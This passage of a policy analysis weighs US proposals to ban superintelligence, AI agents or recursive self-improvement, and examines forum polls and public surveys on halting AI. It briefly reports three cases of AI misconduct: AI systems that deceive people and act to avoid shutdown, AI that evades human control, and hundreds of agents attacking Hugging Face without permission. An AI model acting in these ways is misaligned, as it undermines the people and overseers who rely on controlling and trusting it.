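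The opposite criticism is that a domestic halt would give others the lead. ITIF makes this criticism of the bill, and Casar says he has heard it from people in the tech industry. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written before the bill's full text was available, makes a more sympathetic version. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and would consider a pause of several years, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

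How much of its lead the United States would lose in a domestic halt depends on how long the halt lasts. If the nearest Chinese company needs about six months to catch up, as MIRI's researchers expect, a pause of three or four months would give up much of the lead but not all of it. A pause until a new department had opened, hired its staff and written its rules could easily last more than six months. If the United States kept a permanent ban while others continued, the eventual result would be the last row of the payoff table.

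The sponsors want other countries to stop too. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad, but the domestic ban wouldn't wait for those agreements. Supporters could reply that a country is more credible in asking others to stop if it has already stopped itself. That may be true, but the country would also have given up what it could have offered in exchange.

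Congress could make the strictest parts of the ban take effect only once China had adopted matching ones. That would answer the race argument, but conditions like this can delay an agreement indefinitely. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and after thirty years some still have not. A less demanding option is for the United States to impose a short pause at once and extend it only if China joins.

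A British parliamentarian outside the government has proposed a bill on advanced AI, but few such private member's bills become law unless ministers find time for them. A British ban would have some practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google's researchers in California could continue the work. The race argument is weaker for Britain than for the United States, because a country that is unlikely to win gives up less by stopping. Britain's main influence would come from persuading others.

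### What a Democratic Congress could change

The Sanders-Casar bill had little chance in the Republican Congress where it was introduced. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The House and Senate versions of the bill were still in committee and will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

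The new majorities will control which bills get hearings and votes, and their committees will be able to summon company executives and demand documents. Passing a shutdown would be harder. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Some Democrats also don't want a ban. In his September statement, Khanna asked for inspections and standards, and several possible presidential candidates have released their own regulatory plans.

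Casar appears to have drawn the same conclusion. Reason reports that in November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. He had posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term only once and never defines it. The precursor rule on automating research comes closest, but Congress would have to decide how much help from AI counts as automation now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

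The sponsors of the ban come closest to the companies on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants legal speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Casar wants to ban it until people have better control. They could probably agree on a rule that AI systems may not start a large training run without a person's decision. They would disagree about almost any stricter rule, including whether companies may use AI to do most of the research as long as employees remain formally in charge. Even the strictest version would leave people free to build better models themselves, so it would slow the race without ending it. Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto, and it would bind Chinese companies only if Beijing adopted the same rule.

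## How much support do the two proposals have, and why?

Only two polls seem to have asked about both proposals by name, and about 70 people answered them. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, ran both in August 2025. He posted one on LessWrong, whose members often call themselves rationalists and have argued about AI risk for years. He posted the other on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Denkenberger wanted to find out where members stood, because some critics accused these communities of wanting to speed AI up and others accused them of wanting to stop it.

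### Thirty voters on LessWrong

Denkenberger posted each option as a separate comment and asked readers to agree or disagree with it. They could agree with as many options as they liked, and he thought they were agreeing with any they considered good, even if it wasn't sufficient. About 30 people had voted after three days. The table combines his summary of the results in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* with each option's position on the 21-step scale from his other poll, on which higher numbers are meant to be stricter.

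| Position on the scale | Option | Result on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pause if AI greatly speeds up AI progress | Strong support |
| 13 | Ban AI agents | Near-zero support |
| 14 | Pause if AI causes a major disaster | Strong support |
| 16 | Make AI progress very slow | Strong support |
| 17 | Pause if there is mass unemployment | Near-zero support |
| 18 | Pause now, globally | Strongest support |
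| 19 | Pause now, in one country | Near-zero support |
| 20 | Shut AI down for decades | Moderate support |
| 21 | Never build AGI | Strong opposition |

The agent ban got less support than four stricter options, including the shutdown. If voters had seen the options as steps along one path, support should have fallen steadily down the table. Voters who wanted a shutdown could also have agreed with the agent ban as a first step, but at least some of them evidently didn't. They may not have seen it as a step towards a shutdown, since it leaves companies free to train better models.

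"Near-zero support" for banning agents probably reflects an even split or a lack of interest rather than general rejection. LessWrong displays a net score for each comment, with disagreements subtracted from agreements. The score would be 1 if 14 people agreed with the ban and 13 disagreed, or if one person agreed and nobody else voted. If nobody had agreed and 20 people had disagreed, the score would have been −20, and Denkenberger would presumably have reported opposition, as he did for never building AGI.

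By the same reasoning, "moderate support" for the shutdown suggests that agreement outweighed disagreement. That would be a surprisingly good result for such a drastic proposal, even among people who worry about AI. But Denkenberger didn't publish the number of votes on each side, and LessWrong gives more weight to strong votes from long-standing members. With only 30 voters, one or two such votes could have changed the result from "near zero" to "moderate".

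### One point on a scale

Each voter on the Effective Altruism Forum chose a single point on the scale. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* gives the results as percentages of 39 votes, so the number of people in each group can be calculated. Denkenberger doesn't list which options he put in each group, so the last column is inferred from the options' wording.

| Group | Share | People | Options it probably includes |
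|---|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 | Only this one |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 | Global pause, pause in one country, shutdown for decades |
| Pause after a particular event | 21% | 8 | Disaster, mass unemployment, much faster AI progress |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 | Agent ban and six other measures |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 | No regulations and no subsidy |
| Accelerate | 5% | 2 | Subsidies for a safer American laboratory |

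There is no separate figure for either proposal. If the grouping is right, at most ten people chose the shutdown and at most twelve chose the agent ban, and either number could be zero. Even if the 39 voters had been a random sample of the forum's members, the true share for "pause now" could have been anywhere from about 12% to 40%. The sample was not random, because people chose whether to vote, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to. The 2026 summit survey, with 59 respondents, had a similar selection problem.

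A count of votes at position 13 wouldn't measure support for banning agents anyway, because, as Denkenberger warned, people might average their positions. Someone who supported a liability law (position 9) and a pause after mass unemployment (position 17) might reasonably choose 13, halfway between them, without wanting to ban agents. One voter, writing as Arepo, had nearly this combination of views. Arepo weakly favoured moderate regulation, but realised after voting that some of the conditional pauses further along the scale also appealed.

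The strict end of the scale has the same problem. The poll put its numbered options under a general statement, "We should slow AI down", and a voter called bhrdwj explained that choosing maximum agreement was meant to stress how important it is to slow AI down enough and coordinate well, not to emphasise a total shutdown. If others did the same, fewer than five people wanted AGI never to be built.

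The two polls are also less contradictory than they look. Strong opposition on LessWrong to never building AGI is compatible with 13% support for that option on the other forum. If 5 of 39 people (13%) agreed with an option and the other 34 disagreed, its net score would be −29.

### What the voters said

Few people explained their votes, and nearly all who did were on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their comments are more about slowing AI in general than about either proposal.

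The clearest objection to strict measures was political. A voter called qwertyops900 would accept anything from about 9 to 15 on the scale, but disliked going above 11 because "it starts to feel authoritarian". This voter still thought stricter measures might be right, since AI could relieve a great deal of suffering but could also be immensely dangerous. The agent ban is within the voter's acceptable range but above 11, so this comment is the closest any voter came to giving a reason against the ban, although it is about how strict a measure is and doesn't mention agents.

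Denkenberger was hesitant about a pause because it might become permanent, use up the world's only chance to pause, or lead to greater danger when it ended. He was also concerned about the background risk in his break-even argument. But he thought a pause could be worthwhile if AI began to progress much faster than it did in August 2025. By that standard, the case for a pause has grown stronger since then, because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

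People on both forums raised the problem of coordination. It was bhrdwj's main worry, and a LessWrong member pointed out that the option of never building AGI would need China's cooperation. The results fit this concern well, since a global pause came first while the same pause in one country had near-zero support.

Søren Elverlin favoured slowing down because he expects AI to kill everyone otherwise. Arepo thought effective altruists greatly overstate the case for expecting extinction and understate the potential benefits of AI, and could imagine regulation backfiring in many ways.

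Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who works at MIRI) was the voter most in favour of acceleration when he commented. He thought the AI of 2025 was no more dangerous than smartphones and needed no special rules yet. Once agents became much better, he would make people liable for the harm they cause and give AI systems economic rights, such as owning property and signing contracts. This is almost the opposite of banning agents, but both positions are based on the expectation that agents will become powerful.

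### Why did the agent ban do so badly?

No voter on either forum explained this result, and on LessWrong nobody replied to the option. Several explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

Some voters may have disagreed because "AI agents" is hard to define. Others may not have wanted to lose tools they used, since both forums have many members who write software. People who mainly fear superintelligence may have thought the ban targeted the wrong thing, because companies could keep training more capable models without selling agents. Those who wanted a global pause may have thought it would make an agent ban unnecessary.

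The option to ban a certain level of autonomous code writing could help separate these explanations. This narrower ban should have done better if vagueness was the problem, but just as badly if voters were protecting their coding tools. Denkenberger's summary doesn't include the result for this option.

The votes are also old. They were cast in August 2025, when agents were much weaker, and almost a year before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. That attack could have changed minds in either direction, because it showed both what agents can do without permission and how much defenders rely on them. Repeating the poll would take little effort, and it would be more useful with a definition of agents and a published count of votes on each side.

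### Large surveys about stopping AI

No large public survey appears to have asked about banning AI agents or about halting AI for decades. Several have asked about a halt of unspecified length or a ban on superintelligence, and some of the organisations behind these surveys want a particular answer.

The Future of Life Institute organised both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Three days before the 2025 statement, it published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path", surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal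 within days of its announcement, according to Common Dreams.

Later that month Bryson Gillette, the communications firm that had carried out the Future of Life Institute's survey, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the results. Two polls from organisations that don't campaign on AI policy also appeared in September: Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

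| Survey | What people could choose | Share who chose to stop or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | Support or oppose an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, first pairing | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
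| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Quinnipiac University | One of four speeds of development | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, second pairing | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or safety standards | 21% |
| CBS News | Views on speed, including stopping AI completely | Very few |

The results of these surveys differ by 40 points because the alternative to the ban was different, not because opinion shifted. The two AI Policy Institute results come from the same people on the same two days.

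### A ban compared with what?

The ban described in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) would make it illegal, "for the time being", to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones until further research proved them safe. That is close to what most written shutdown proposals would do, except that "for the time being" doesn't sound like decades. The ban won by 63% to 17% when the only alternative was no regulation of AI developers, but lost by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Safety measures also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

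The institute interprets support for the ban mostly as a rejection of unregulated AI. A similar pair of questions about local data centres supports this reading. 57% wanted to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety, security and job protections. The ban was worded identically in both questions.

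But the safety measures in the survey were unusually attractive. Companies would have to build in guardrails that prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons and "from evading human control". Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the second. MIRI's researchers favour a halt because they think developers can't do it with present methods, so a voter who agreed with them would have had to choose between a ban and a promise they didn't think companies could keep. The 66% result shows that most people prefer safe AI to no new AI, but not what they would want if safety measures might fail.

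Another answer suggests that some would want to wait. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Taken literally, that is a prohibition that ends once a condition is met, much like the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement. Many of the same people must have chosen safety measures over a ban a few questions later. They may have seen no conflict, since companies would have to make AI safe first under either answer. The word "ban" may also have put some of them off.

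Questions that ask people to judge each policy separately have a different weakness, because respondents can support policies that conflict. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of that survey, shows that among people who scored badly on a quiz about what AI can do, an immediate pause was one of the two most popular policies, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever policy they were asked about.

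The quiz also weakens the institute's conclusion that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. Among respondents with high scores, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and someone who has read about those abilities has probably also read warnings about them. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, though they may have overrated themselves.

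### What people think a halt would cost

Poll questions about a pause can also leave out its drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute says it generally paired each policy with the strongest objection to it, but its questions about a ban did not mention delayed medicines or competition with China. Those are the two reasons CBS News found for not stopping AI altogether. Respondents to its survey of 2,051 adults wanted companies to slow down, but most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

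Support also depends on what would end the halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found very few people who wanted AI stopped completely. "Until their safety can be evaluated" suggests a temporary delay, perhaps a year or two of testing, while "completely" suggests giving up AI for good, possibly including the systems people already use. A shutdown for decades is somewhere between the two, and these polls don't show how many of the 30% would still support a halt in its fifteenth year.

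The closest evidence on support for very long halts is the share of people who would never allow a technology. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 17% said the same of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks. On the Effective Altruism Forum, 13% of 39 voters chose never to build AGI, a term that usually means something close to expert-level AI. The comparison is rough with so few voters, but it gives no sign that the forum's members are more extreme than the public on this point.

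People can still support a prohibition after considering strong arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey that asked 1,202 adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. Before answering, they read a briefing and strong arguments from both sides, which experts from each side had checked. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies who ignored it would gain an advantage. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty and for an international agency to enforce it, and support was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats.

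Support for the weapons treaty had been 81% in 2024, so it may be falling. People would also have to give up much more under a shutdown than under a ban on one kind of weapon, including possible medical advances such as new cancer treatments. But the survey shows that people who hear the race argument don't necessarily turn against a ban. A similar survey about a long AI halt, presenting the strongest arguments about medicine, China and extinction, would be far more informative than another question about whether people support a pause.

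### Autonomy and human control

The weapons treaty is also useful evidence about agents, since it would ban a kind of AI because of what it can do without a person. Other surveys also find that people want humans involved in grave decisions. Rocco's *New Poll* reports that 75% of Americans agree that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgement. The poll came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority.

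These answers fit a rule requiring human approval for high-stakes actions much better than a ban on agents, which would also cover AI travel agents and coding assistants. People can object to software deciding who gets parole and still be happy for it to book a hotel, so the answers don't amount to support for a ban. The Rutgers survey also found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and that 27% used AI every day.

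A Future of Life Institute survey came closer to asking about agents, though it didn't use the word. It described expert-level AI as "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals", and 57% of respondents said that nobody should develop it, or at least not until it is proven controllable and safe. But the description also included the ability to diagnose patients as well as a specialist does and to run a company for years. Respondents may have been reacting more to these abilities, or to the threat to jobs, than to autonomy.

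Quinnipiac asked about agents directly, but not about banning them. It found that 33% of Americans worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% worried more about people using AI to do so. Criminals use agents, so a ban would partly address the second worry, but they are also the people most likely to ignore it.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have changed general attitudes toward AI much. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026, before the attack, and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, about the same as in March. Worry about rogue agents could still have grown without changing these answers, because the attack was a break-in at a software company and affected few people's daily lives.

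### Would the public accept international control?

A worldwide shutdown would need inspectors whom Americans trusted to monitor American companies. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78% rated oversight of the most capable AI systems 6 or higher, and 72% rated American leadership in AI 6 or higher.

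Despite caring so much about leading, people were open to international bodies. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, partnerships between several countries, and between governments and companies, were more popular than the American government or private firms alone. The people who thought oversight most important were especially likely to choose a multinational partnership.

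This is encouraging for supporters of an international agreement, but the most common answer was "none of the above", so many people had no preference or trusted nobody on the list. The question was also about running advanced AI, while the job of inspectors under a shutdown would be to stop companies from building it. Someone might trust a group of friendly countries to operate a powerful system but still object to Chinese inspectors in a data centre in Texas.

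### What the polls mean for Congress

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. Republican voters are more open to a ban than Republican politicians have been. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of them supported the Sanders-Casar proposal, and 56% chose the AI Policy Institute's temporary ban over no regulation, but only 18% chose it over safety measures.

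Surveys agree less about which age groups are worried. The AI Policy Institute found that older voters were much more likely to be concerned about AI, the Associated Press poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow age. The questions differed, so all three results could be right, but a campaign that relied on just one could easily target the wrong voters.

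*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Since the poll combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have cared more about a data centre near their home than about superintelligence.

Many others care mainly about work. In the Associated Press poll, roughly eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. LessWrong's voters gave near-zero support to a pause triggered by mass unemployment. The two groups could vote for the same halt and then disagree about when to end it. Proof that a new model was safely under human control would satisfy someone who feared extinction, but not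 a truck driver who expected the model to take his job.

Safety regulation is an easier way for politicians to win a majority than either proposal. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to regulate the work that Casar wants to ban. The rewritten bill would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models.
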